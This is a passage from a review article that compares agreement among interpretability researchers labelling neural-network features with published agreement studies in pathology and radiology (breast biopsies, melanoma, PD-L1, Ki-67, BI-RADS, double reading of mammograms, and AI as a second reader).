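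The experiment doesn't show whether other people would have removed the same features. Raw agreement would be a poor measure of this, because two people who each removed 55 of the 67 at random would agree on 71% of them. The task was also fairly easy, since many of the features detected gendered names or pronouns. A feature that fires on "maternity ward" would be harder to judge. One person might keep it because it indicates nursing, while another might remove it because it is associated with women. Their classifiers could then treat male nurses differently. Average accuracy could hide such a difference. In the table, two sets of removed features gave the same overall accuracy but differed by 13 percentage points for the worst group.

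### How disagreements add up

The more labels an explanation has, the less likely two people are to agree on all of them. If they agree on each label with probability p, independently of the others, they agree on all n labels with probability pⁿ. When p = 0.9, they agree on all the labels about 35% of the time for ten labels and about 12% of the time for 20. To agree on all ten labels 90% of the time, they would have to agree on each one about 99% of the time.

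Disagreements about labels are unlikely to be independent in a real graph. Researchers use neighbouring nodes to interpret a feature, so one early difference can affect several later labels. Suppose two people label graphs of ten nodes and agree on 90% of individual labels. If they agree on either all ten labels or none in each graph, they agree completely on 90% of graphs. If they disagree on exactly one label in every graph, they never agree completely. The rate of agreement on individual labels is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of agreement on whole explanations.

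Differences in difficulty between graphs also affect how often people agree on every label in a graph. Suppose half the graphs are easy and half are hard, and people agree on 99% of labels in the easy ones and 81% in the hard ones. Average agreement is still 90%, but people agree on all ten labels in (0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰)/2 = 51% of graphs.

Many explanations also don't require people to agree on every label. If one person labels a node "digital" and another labels it "words starting with D", they may still explain the acronym in the same way. But a disagreement about a node that connects two halves of a circuit could change the whole explanation. Researchers would therefore learn more from comparing the final explanations, and the predictions people draw from them, than from multiplying the agreement rates for individual labels.

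### Judging how strong a claim is

People who accept the same circuit may still disagree about what its discoverers have claimed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers using a three-level ladder of causal evidence. The lowest level is association, such as a feature being active when the model refuses a request. The middle level is intervention, such as switching off a component and seeing the output change. The highest level is counterfactual and concerns what would have happened in a particular case. The study also places at this level claims that a component is necessary or that a circuit is the only one.

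Seven language models used the same written instructions to code the level of each paper's method and the level of its claim. A claim has a gap if its level is higher than the method's.

| Judgment | Krippendorff's α (95% interval) | All seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the method | 0.66 (0.53–0.77) | 69.9% |
| Level of the claim | 0.56 (0.48–0.62) | 34.4% |
| Size of the gap | 0.56 (0.50–0.61) | 41.4% |
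| Confidence in the coding | 0.11 (0.06–0.16) | 5.9% |

The models agreed more about what an experiment could establish than about what a sentence claimed. Only their agreement about experiments reached 0.6, the target the researchers had set in advance. Claims are harder to code because their wording can be ambiguous. For example, "the circuit" can mean "the circuit we found" or "the only circuit". Under the instructions, the phrase counted as a sign of the second, stronger claim, even if the paper later mentioned other possible circuits.

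These disagreements affect the study's main result, that roughly half of the claims can be read as stronger than their evidence. The exact figure, 53.5%, came from a first round of coding by Claude Opus 4.5 with human oversight. In the standardised comparison, the share ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 41.9%.

Joshi and colleagues describe the comparison as a check on consistency, not validity, because the models' training data overlap. The two Anthropic models agreed more than any other pair on the levels of both methods and claims, which fits this concern. People checked some of the coding, but the study doesn't measure agreement between human readers.

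### Subjective parts and objective tests

Some researchers argue that the choice of variables is a more fundamental problem than inconsistent labels. In a causal analysis, researchers test how changing one variable affects another, so they have to define the variables first, and no causal method can do this for them. In practice, people choose variables that seem meaningful and check them against examples. Two people who choose differently may be asking different causal questions. For instance, whether "the model's representation of Michael Jordan" causes the model to answer "basketball" depends on whether that representation includes the features for "Michael" and for other celebrities.

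The choice of examples creates a similar problem for labels. Joshi and colleagues point out that if honest texts in a dataset also tend to be formal, the labels "honesty" and "formality" could fit a feature equally well, much as "postponement" and "lateness" both fitted the invented feature.

One reply is that interventions can test a circuit whatever anyone calls its nodes. Marks and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance a circuit C preserves when they replace the activations of everything outside it with average values:

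faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves all the performance that replacing everything would remove. The formula doesn't use labels, so two people who disagree about every label would get the same score. Ameisen and colleagues similarly found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of actually removing it.

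Intervention experiments can give convincing evidence about which components matter, but people still choose what to test. Marks and colleagues limited one verb circuit to 86 nodes to keep annotation manageable, and its faithfulness was only 0.21. Ameisen and colleagues usually intervened on whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest. Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful intervention doesn't rule out other circuits that would produce the same behaviour. Two people could therefore propose different circuits that both pass the same test.

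A successful intervention also does not show that a name is right. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* studied prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which the model first has to identify Texas. Suppressing the group of features for this step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. The result for the Dallas prompt would be the same whether people called the group "Texas" or "southern states". A prompt about Atlanta could distinguish between the two names, because a group for southern states should also be active there, while a group for Texas should not.

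## Agreement among pathologists

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Like someone reading a dashboard, they look for a pattern in complicated evidence and name it, often without any independent test that could confirm it. Pathologists have run much larger studies of agreement than interpretability researchers have, some with more than a hundred people.

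### Breast biopsies

In 2015, a study of 115 pathologists from eight US states caused concern in the profession. It seemed to suggest that nearly 25% of their breast biopsy diagnoses might be wrong, according to *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a discussion in the trade magazine CLP.

The researchers chose 240 biopsies, used one slide from each, and divided the slides into four sets of 60. Each pathologist diagnosed one set alone, without standard definitions, which gave 6,900 diagnoses. The four categories, from least to most severe, were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer (cancer that has spread into the surrounding tissue).

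*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how a panel of three experts set the reference labels. The experts first diagnosed every slide independently, then discussed their disagreements around a shared microscope until they reached a consensus.

| Reference diagnosis | Slides | Participants' diagnoses that matched | Panel members' first diagnoses that matched |
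|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | 97% |
| All | 240 | 75% | 90% |

The pathologists nearly always recognised invasive cancer, but matched the panel on fewer than half of the atypia slides. They gave atypia slides a less serious diagnosis than the panel did 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time.

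The panel members' first diagnoses shaped the consensus, so the last column doesn't show that they were more skilled. All three initially agreed on 180 slides. If those diagnoses became the final labels, then 110 of the 180 first diagnoses of the other 60 slides (three per slide) matched the final label. If the panel had always sided with a two-to-one majority, 120 would have matched. So for about ten slides, the panel probably settled on a diagnosis that only one member had given at first. One of these slides had a tiny area of invasive cancer that two members had missed, so a majority vote would have mislabeled it.

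A confident panel member may also persuade the others of a mistake during discussion. The researchers acknowledged having no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did. However, the results barely changed when they relabelled 17 disputed slides with the participants' most common diagnosis, so an unusual panel is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

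The choice of slides matters more. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US government patient-safety website, notes that the researchers deliberately chose relatively difficult specimens. Atypia made up 30% of the slides but only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, so the study doesn't show that a quarter of ordinary diagnoses are wrong.

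Pathologists also had some idea of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel 82% of the time when they didn't want a second opinion and 63% of the time when they did.

### Skin lesions, diagnosed twice

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, studied 187 pathologists and 240 skin biopsies, ranging from ordinary moles to advanced melanoma. Each pathologist diagnosed 48 biopsies. The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for the same lesion, and 36 pathologists gave one lesion 18 different terms. The researchers sorted the terms into five classes by the treatment each called for. Even then, two pathologists put a lesion in the same class only 55% of the time (κ = 0.42).

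At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists diagnosed the same glass slides again without being told they had seen them before. They chose the same class 67% of the time (κ = 0.57).

| Class of the first diagnosis | Another pathologist agreed | Same pathologist agreed later |
|---|---|---|
| I (such as an ordinary mole) | 71% | 77% |
| II (such as a moderately abnormal mole) | 25% | 35% |
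| III (such as melanoma in situ) | 45% | 60% |
| IV (thin invasive melanoma) | 46% | 63% |
| V (thicker invasive melanoma) | 77% | 83% |

Pathologists disagreed with a colleague 45% of the time and with their own earlier diagnosis 33% of the time. So much of the disagreement between colleagues probably comes from borderline lesions that the same person might classify either way, and less from firmly held differences. The human feature studies in the earlier sections have no repeat judgments by the same person, so we can't make this comparison for features.

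Different standards also played a part. The main reference labels came from a panel of three dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin. In the three middle classes, where a participant's diagnosis could be more or less serious than the panel's, 86% of the diagnoses that differed were less serious. Careless mistakes would be unlikely to be so one-sided, so the panel probably had a lower threshold than the participants for calling a lesion serious.

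A reference label can depend on who sets it and when, and *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* gives two reasons. Dermatopathologists are more likely than general surgical pathologists to call certain borderline lesions melanoma. Standards also change over time. In one hospital's study, pathologists re-examined lesions after 20 years and classed about a third of those originally diagnosed as moles as melanomas.

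Elmore and colleagues also compared the diagnoses with two other sets of reference labels: the most common diagnosis among all participants and the most common among those with specialist training. More than 40% of diagnoses in the middle classes differed from the reference, whichever set they used.

As in the breast study, difficult cases were overrepresented. Participants matched the panel on 52% of diagnoses. Elmore and colleagues estimate that the panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses in ordinary practice, where about 83% of lesions are in class I. The estimate is higher because the mix of cases is easier, not because the pathologists are more skilled, and the middle classes would be just as difficult.

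### Cut-offs and rare answers

Some disagreements arise because a treatment rule divides a continuous scale. PD-L1 is a protein found on some tumour cells, and doctors use the share of cells that carry it to decide which lung cancer patients should receive immunotherapy, with cut-offs at 1% and 50%. Hondelink, Hüyük and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, had three pathologists independently estimate this share for 199 samples. All three chose the same category for 124 samples (62%), and any two agreed 75% of the time (Fleiss' κ = 0.61). Their estimates differed by eight percentage points on average, which can be enough to move a patient across a cut-off.

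The paper reports that all three pathologists agreed on 61% of samples "around" the 1% cut-off and 65% of samples "around" the 50% cut-off. However, these two groups included every sample, split by whether the average estimate was below 25%, so a sample averaging 20% counted as "around" the 1% cut-off. Agreement on samples that were actually close to a cut-off was probably lower.

Pathologists agreed more about the 50% cut-off than the 1% cut-off in Hacıhasanoglu, Bambul Sıgırcı and colleagues' *PD-L1 Assessment in Needle Core Biopsies of Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2024). Four pathologists assessed 60 needle biopsies, and κ was 0.95 for the category of 50% or more, 0.48 for below 1% and 0.39 for the range between. One pathologist put 16 samples below 1% and another put 35 there. Judging whether at least 1% of tumour cells are stained is evidently harder than recognising a heavily stained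 tumour, much as a feature's weak activations are harder to interpret than its strong ones.

Pathologists also disagreed more often on samples with crushed tissue. At least one disagreed with the others on 15 of those 20 samples, compared with 14 of the 40 without crushed tissue.

Pathology also has real examples of how prevalence affects κ. Humaran, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a New Standard*, tested a microscope for examining fresh breast tissue around the time of surgery. Two pathologists independently assessed 146 specimens. The last column below is calculated from the published agreement and κ.

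| Question | Same answer | κ | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a tumour? | 97.3% | 0.942 | 53% |
| Is the specimen suitable for assessment? | 98.6% | 0.651 | 96% |
| Are there artefacts? | 84.2% | 0.355 | 76% |

The pathologists disagreed about suitability for two specimens and about tumours for four, but κ is much lower for suitability because nearly every specimen was suitable. The figures suggest that the pathologists agreed that about two specimens were unsuitable. If they had disagreed about the suitability of one more specimen, κ for suitability would have fallen to about 0.56.

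The pathologists disagreed about artefacts in 23 specimens, so prevalence doesn't explain the result. Humaran and colleagues point out that there are no universally accepted criteria for recognising artefacts in these images.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Two pathologists may give the same diagnosis based on different visual signs. Dasgupta, de Jonge and colleagues tested this in a ring study, in which the same slides circulate among several laboratories (*Histological interpretation of differentiated vulvar intraepithelial neoplasia (dVIN) remains challenging*, 2021). Nine Dutch and Belgian pathologists examined 36 slides for dVIN, a precursor of vulvar cancer that can look like inflamed skin. They gave a diagnosis and recorded which of 15 visual signs were present and how useful each was.

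| Judgment | Fleiss' κ | Rated "very useful" |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of dVIN | 0.42 | – |
| Cell nuclei retained in the surface layer | 0.57 | 19% |
| Many dividing cells | 0.45 | 3% |
| Abnormal nuclei visible at low magnification | 0.42 | 16% |
| Angular nuclei | 0.32 | 18% |
| Cobblestone appearance | 0.22 | 24% |
| Enlarged nucleoli | 0.10 | 9% |

The pathologists agreed less on 12 of the 15 signs than on the diagnosis. They most often rated the cobblestone appearance as very useful, but they frequently disagreed about whether it was present. They agreed more on the number of dividing cells but rarely found it useful.

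The pathologists agreed more on the diagnosis than on most of the signs, probably because a diagnosis draws on many signs at once, so mistakes about individual signs can cancel out. Some signs may also have been rare, which would lower their κ. In either case, agreement on a diagnosis is weak evidence that people would agree on the reasons for it. Similarly, two raters might both accept the label "postponement" for a feature, one because of the texts that activate it and the other because of the words it promotes, and then disagree once either the texts or the words changed.

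Researchers can ask raters to record their reasons. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experts marked the regions of each slide that supported their diagnosis, then met to agree on the diagnoses and the regions. Raters of neural network features could similarly mark the texts that determined their label.

Dasgupta and colleagues also compared the majority diagnoses with a stain for p53, a protein whose staining pattern often reveals a mutation linked to dVIN. The stain was abnormal on 17 of the 23 slides that most pathologists had diagnosed as dVIN and on none of the other 13. This supports the majority diagnoses overall, but a larger majority didn't always mean an abnormal stain. In two of the paper's examples, the stain was normal on a slide that all nine pathologists diagnosed as dVIN and abnormal on a slide that split them five to four. A normal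 stain doesn't rule out dVIN, so the unanimous diagnosis may still have been right.

A shared workplace can make judgments seem more reproducible than they are. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found substantial agreement among pathologists at one hospital on enlarged nucleoli and several other signs, but in the ring study κ for enlarged nucleoli was only 0.10. Dasgupta and colleagues suspect that the pathologists at the one hospital had developed similar standards because they worked closely together. This is a concern for feature studies in which all the raters are co-authors, since other researchers may not share their standards.

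### Training and counting rules

The best-documented improvement in agreement involves Ki-67, a protein in dividing cells that helps doctors judge how aggressive a breast cancer is. Pathologists report the percentage of tumour cells that stain for it. An international working group measured agreement between laboratories in three phases, summarised in *Analytical validation of a standardized scoring protocol for Ki67* (Leung, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016).

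| Phase | Material | Method | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small tissue samples | Each laboratory's own | 0.71 |
| 2 | Small tissue samples | Shared training and scoring rules | 0.94 |
| 3 | 30 biopsies, 22 laboratories | Shared training and rules, but pathologists choose which areas to count | 0.87 |

In phase 1 of *An international Ki67 reproducibility study* (Polley, Leung, McShane and colleagues, 2013), laboratories' average scores for the same 100 cases ranged from 7.1% to 23.9%, even though one laboratory had stained all the samples. The laboratories had selected different areas of the tumour, used different counting methods and disagreed about which cells were stained. Counting cells gave more consistent results than estimating by eye.

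In the later phases, pathologists therefore followed instructions on what to count. In phase 3, they completed an online calibration exercise and then counted 100 cells in each of four areas. A second method, counting 500 cells in the most heavily stained area, had a slightly lower ICC of 0.84. A small change in the chosen area could move one tumour's score from 8.6% to 26%.

The rise from 0.71 to 0.94 is large, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and the phases didn't separate the effect of training from that of the rules. Training alone may not be enough, since Hondelink and colleagues cite a study in which an hour of training did not improve agreement on PD-L1. A shared workplace may also help. Shui, Yu and colleagues' *An Interobserver Reproducibility Analysis of Ki67 Visual Assessment in Breast Cancer* (2015) reports ICCs of 0.904 and 0.894 for Ki-67 among five pathologists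 at one hospital.

Laboratories still disagreed near the cut-off after their overall agreement improved. For 19 of the 30 biopsies in phase 3, at least one laboratory's score fell between 10% and 20%, the range in which doctors usually set the cut-off, but no biopsy was scored in that range by every laboratory. The working group later recommended using only scores of 5% or less and 30% or more, which is sensible when people can't classify the middle of the scale reliably. *Evaluation of the international Ki67 working group cut point recommendations* tested these cut-offs on samples from 307 women, and the scores of two trained pathologists had an ICC of 0.82.

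### Fewer categories and more evidence

Another way to raise agreement is to merge categories. In *Improving the Diagnosis of Endometrial Hyperplasia Using Computerized Analysis and Immunohistochemical Biomarkers* (Sanderson, Esnal-Zufiaurre and colleagues, 2022), two experts classified 125 samples of overgrown womb lining under two schemes. The older scheme has four types of overgrowth, and the newer one mainly distinguishes benign overgrowth from a precancerous form. The experts agreed on 64 samples under the older scheme (51%, κ = 0.33) and 84 under the newer one (67%, κ = 0.48).

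Some of this gain is automatic, because fewer categories leave fewer ways to disagree. But the new definitions also seem to have helped. Under the older scheme, the experts disagreed on 47 samples about whether to use the most serious precancerous category. Under the newer one, 32 of the 41 remaining disagreements could have changed a patient's treatment, so merging categories had mainly removed the less important disagreements.

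Elmore and colleagues' five classes also group terms that call for the same treatment. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* reports an earlier test of these classes, in which 16 experts diagnosed 48 lesions with an average weighted κ of 0.70 to 0.72. This is much higher than the 0.42 in Elmore and colleagues' study, but weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, and the readers were all specialists.

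Giving pathologists more evidence can also improve agreement. In Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues' *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* (2009), ten pathologists first diagnosed 99 skin lesions from the slides alone. They then received the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, followed by a clinical diagnosis, a photograph and a magnified image of the skin. Unanimous diagnoses rose from 36 to 51, and κ from 0.57 to 0.67.

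Most of the rise in κ, to 0.64, came when pathologists were given age, sex and location, before they saw the clinical diagnosis, so anchoring on another doctor's opinion can't explain most of it. Part of the explanation is that pathologists became more willing to commit to a diagnosis. The number of lesions that at least one of them called "unknown" fell from 32 to 9 at this step. The study had no independent reference to check the diagnoses against, so it doesn't show whether they also became more accurate.

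### Automated scoring

Software can apply the same rule to every slide, but the rule may be wrong. Hondelink and colleagues' algorithm chose the same PD-L1 category as the pathologists' average in 79% of cases, while two pathologists agreed in 75%. This comparison favours the algorithm, because an average of three people is less noisy than one person's estimate. The algorithm also couldn't score 19 of the 139 test samples. The study didn't test whether pathologists would agree more often if they saw the algorithm's score, which would require them to assess samples both with and without it.

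*Evaluation of the international Ki67 working group cut point recommendations* shows that a scoring method can agree fairly well with people overall and still differ from them in how well its high scores predict something else. Image-analysis software had ICCs of 0.79 and 0.76 with the two pathologists, close to their ICC of 0.82 with each other. But of the tumours each pathologist scored at 30% or more, 42% and 51% had a high-risk result on a genetic test that estimates the chance of recurrence, compared with only 28% of the tumours the software scored that high.

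### Applying these lessons to features

Instructions for feature raters could follow the Ki-67 rules by specifying how many texts to read from each part of the activation range and how many must fit the explanation. Raters could also calibrate on practice features with feedback. The gains might be smaller than for Ki-67, because pathologists mostly agree on what a stained cell looks like, whereas raters counting the texts that fit "postponement" would still have to decide whether to include a text about a late ferry.

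Merging categories works in pathology because doctors know which distinctions affect treatment. Decisions about features have a similar shared list of distinctions that matter, but free-text labels do not. For example, Kim and colleagues' "Missed Syntax" and "Missed Context" could become one category, because both mean that a feature needs a better explanation. As with the womb samples, this would leave the more consequential disagreements in place, because the experts differed mainly over whether a feature was well explained or just noisy.

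Pathologists have years of training with established categories, and many still changed their diagnoses of the same slides. Interpretability researchers have no obvious reason to be more consistent. But the percentages from pathology don't predict the rates for features, since the slides were often among the hardest to diagnose.

The biggest difference is that pathologists can sometimes check a judgment by following patients to see what happens. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 experts reviewed ten difficult breast biopsies. When the patients later had tissue removed, it showed no remaining atypia or cancer, and their next mammograms were normal. Such evidence takes months or years to collect, and treatment can obscure it, because nobody can observe what a lesion would have become once a surgeon has removed it.

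Pathologists can apply another stain to a tissue sample, but they can't change a cell on the slide and watch how the patient responds. Neural network researchers can amplify or suppress a feature, observe the model's output, and repeat the test on thousands of prompts. If two raters' interpretations predict different results for a new text or an intervention, the researchers can run the test, so they have less need for a panel to reach a consensus.

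## Agreement among radiologists

Joann Elmore, who later led the melanoma study described in the previous section, published a study with several colleagues in 1994 on how consistently radiologists read mammograms. Ten radiologists each read the same 150 mammograms without knowing the diagnoses. Twenty-seven of the mammograms came from women with biopsy-confirmed breast cancer, and 123 came from women who showed no evidence of cancer over the next three years.

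The radiologists classed each mammogram as normal, probably benign, indeterminate or suspicious. For a typical pair, weighted agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 78%, and weighted κ was 0.47. Howard's (1994) thesis on the same study, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, describes one pair with 78% weighted agreement who chose the same category for only 71 of the 150 mammograms (47%). All ten radiologists agreed on nine mammograms.

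The radiologists also differed in their recommendations. One radiologist recommended immediate further tests for 11% of the women without cancer, and another for 65%. For 25% of all the women, at least one radiologist recommended routine follow-up while another recommended a biopsy.

That kind of conflict occurred in only 3% of the comparisons between two radiologists. Ten readers form 45 pairs, and one dissenter is enough to put a woman among the 25%. The two percentages imply about five conflicting pairs for each of these women, which could mean that one radiologist recommended a biopsy and five recommended routine follow-up. Kopans (1994) objected in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation* that the study's design had amplified the disagreement. This is a fair criticism of the 25%, which can only rise with more readers, but not of the pairwise figures. The same caution would apply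 to a feature study that reports how often "anyone disagreed".

### Three sources of disagreement

Howard also describes a meeting at which eight of the radiologists discussed mammograms they had read differently. In one case without cancer, three radiologists had rated the mammogram normal, one probably benign, four indeterminate and two suspicious. One radiologist had mistaken an asymmetry near the nipple for cancer. Another had called the mammogram normal and was shocked to see the asymmetry when the film was shown again. A third considered the asymmetry within the normal range.

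Howard identifies three sources of disagreement: radiologists missed a finding, saw it but described it differently, or described it the same way but had different thresholds for concern. Raters could disagree about the slow oven on the invented "postponement" dashboard for the same reasons. Requiring raters to read every row would help only with the first problem. The second needs worked examples, and the third needs an agreed standard.

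### Standard vocabularies

The American College of Radiology developed BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, to make radiologists' descriptions of breast images more uniform. According to *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026), the system was also meant to link findings to recommendations. Radiologists choose standard terms for properties such as a mass's shape and margin, then assign an overall category. Category 3 means probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. Category 4 is divided into 4A, 4B and 4C. PI-RADS is a similar system for prostate MRI.

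In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (2006), five radiologists described 94 breast lesions. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* tested the ultrasound terms again. The table gives κ for each term.

| Property | Mammography, 2006 study | Ultrasound, 2006 study | Ultrasound, other study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Margin | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
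| Orientation | – | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Boundary | – | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Echo pattern | – | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mass density | 0.18 | – | – |
| Calcification distribution | 0.50 | – | – |
| Calcification description | 0.32 | – | – |

Radiologists agreed fairly well on orientation (whether a mass lies parallel to the skin). They agreed least on density, which is a matter of degree. Agreement was also low in the middle of the overall scale. In the second ultrasound study, κ was 0.22 for category 4B, compared with 0.65 for category 5.

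In the 2006 study, κ for the overall category was only 0.28. Yet the share of ratings that were for cancers still rose with the category, from 6% in 4A to 15% in 4B, 53% in 4C and 91% in 5. A scale with low agreement can therefore still be useful on average, though an individual patient's category may depend heavily on who reads the image. The sample included only lesions that had gone to biopsy, and leaving out the obviously healthy cases probably lowered κ.

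Agreement on PI-RADS scores is similar. In *Characterization of high-grade prostate cancer at multiparametric MRI*, 21 radiologists scored 240 lesions using version 2.1. Their κ was 0.43 to 0.47 for senior radiologists and 0.39 for juniors. Revisions to PI-RADS have had mixed effects on agreement. *Standardized Reporting of Prostate MRI* found that κ between more and less experienced readers was 0.39 with version 1 and 0.56 with version 2. But *Inter-reader agreement of the prostate imaging reporting and data system version v2.1*, a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement from version 2.0 to 2.1.

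### What training changes

Bassett, Lewis and colleagues (2002), in *Does Training in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) Improve...*, tested 23 physicians before and after a day of lectures on BI-RADS. The physicians read mammograms of 54 lesions, and the researchers compared their answers with the consensus of three experts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| κ for mass margins and asymmetries | 0.36 | 0.41 |
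| κ for the form of calcifications | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| κ for the overall category | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Cancers for which physicians recommended biopsy | 73% | 88% |
| Benign lesions for which physicians recommended biopsy | 43% | 51% |

Agreement on the distribution of calcifications didn't improve, and neither did the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on where readers set their threshold. The physicians agreed more with the experts and found more cancers, apparently because they had become more willing to recommend a biopsy. Training could likewise make feature raters apply a pass mark more consistently without making them better at telling good labels from bad ones.

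Training may work better when the task has precise rules. In *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, written instructions raised the ICC for measuring part of the urethra from 0.56 to 0.80. Expert-led training raised it from 0.52 to 0.74, so the written instructions worked at least as well.

Changing the vocabulary is another option. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) drops the margin term "microlobulated" because readers could confuse it with the shape term "lobulated". It also replaces "milk of calcium" with "layering", which describes what a radiologist sees instead of its presumed cause. Minichetti and colleagues caution that the new manual's effect on practice is still unclear. Feature raters could also separate observation from interpretation by recording that a feature fires on "delayed" and "postponed" before writing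 that it represents postponement.

### Double reading and arbitration

Breast screening programmes in many European countries have more than one person read each mammogram. In England, two trained readers independently decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, report that 13 of the 46 centres in a large trial used a third reader for arbitration and 33 used a group. Some centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted a recall.

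*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers results for 805,206 women in England. *Screening mammography* has comparable figures for Denmark, and *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* has them for the Netherlands. The English cancer rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Country | Recall rate, one reader | Recall rate, double reading | Cancers per 1,000, one reader | Cancers per 1,000, double reading |
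|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 4.8% | 4.1% | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Denmark | 3.5% | 3.1% | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Netherlands | 3.0% | 3.6% | 6.2 | 7.0 |

In England, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised the recall rate to 6.2%. Arbitration brought the rate below the first reader's own, while the second reader still contributed 9% of the cancers found. These extra cancers were smaller on average and more often confined to the milk ducts. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

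The English comparison probably overstates the gain somewhat, because a cancer that the first reader flagged but arbitration dismissed doesn't count as one the first reader found.

Double reading also depends on the readers' independence. Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% when it was visible. The greater agreement meant that fewer doubtful cases reached arbitration. The centres differed in other ways, so visibility may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison supports the concern about anchoring with much more data than the three reversed labels in Kim and colleagues' feature study.

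### What the English counts say about κ

In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed recall decisions for 401,682 women whose two readers had worked independently. Agreement was 93.6% for first screenings and 97.2% for later ones, when readers usually had earlier mammograms for comparison. But κ was 0.62 for both. Quinn and colleagues conclude that κ is inappropriate for screening because so few women need a recall.

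The counts offer some support for κ. Among women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both readers wanted a recall in 48% of first screenings and 46% of later ones. Overall agreement rose mainly because later screenings had more women whom neither reader flagged.

For later screenings, percent agreement was lower for women with cancer than for women without it (90% against 97%), but κ was higher (0.80 against 0.51). Quinn and colleagues attribute this reversal to prevalence, which does affect κ. But readers were also much better at identifying the same suspicious cases when cancer was present, which percent agreement alone would have hidden. When at least one reader flagged a woman with cancer, both did so 82% of the time, compared with 38% for women without cancer.

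### AI as one of the readers

An AI system can replace one reader, select which mammograms get two readers, or mark suspicious areas for people to check. The MASAI trial in Sweden combined the last two uses and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and double reading detected 73.8%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that emerged between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with double reading (1.76 per 1,000).

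*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared AI-supported and ordinary double reading among 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI replaces the second reader. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women in England and had 22 people arbitrate cases where needed. Long-term follow-up showed which women later developed cancer.

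| | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women sent to arbitration | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Cancers that emerged before the next screening: flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Same cancers: recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening: flagged before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Same cancers: recalled after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Overall, one person with AI was no worse than two people and required fewer readings. But the arbitrators rejected most of the AI's correct early warnings. Some of these rejections were reasonable, because in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI had flagged the woman without marking the right place. In 24 others, it had marked only the cancer.

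Arbitration can remove a correct minority judgment along with many mistakes. For example, a language model might correctly identify a feature's second meaning, and human reviewers might dismiss it as noise. Keeping the rejected interpretation on record would let someone test it later.

### The multi-reader multi-case design

Researchers often use a multi-reader multi-case design to test whether AI or a new reporting system helps radiologists. Many readers interpret the same cases under two conditions, such as with and without AI. Each reader's strictness cancels out of the comparison, as in the paired ratings of the Gated SAE study, but here each case's general difficulty cancels out too. The PI-RADS study with 21 radiologists had this structure, since they all scored the same lesions with versions 2 and 2.1.

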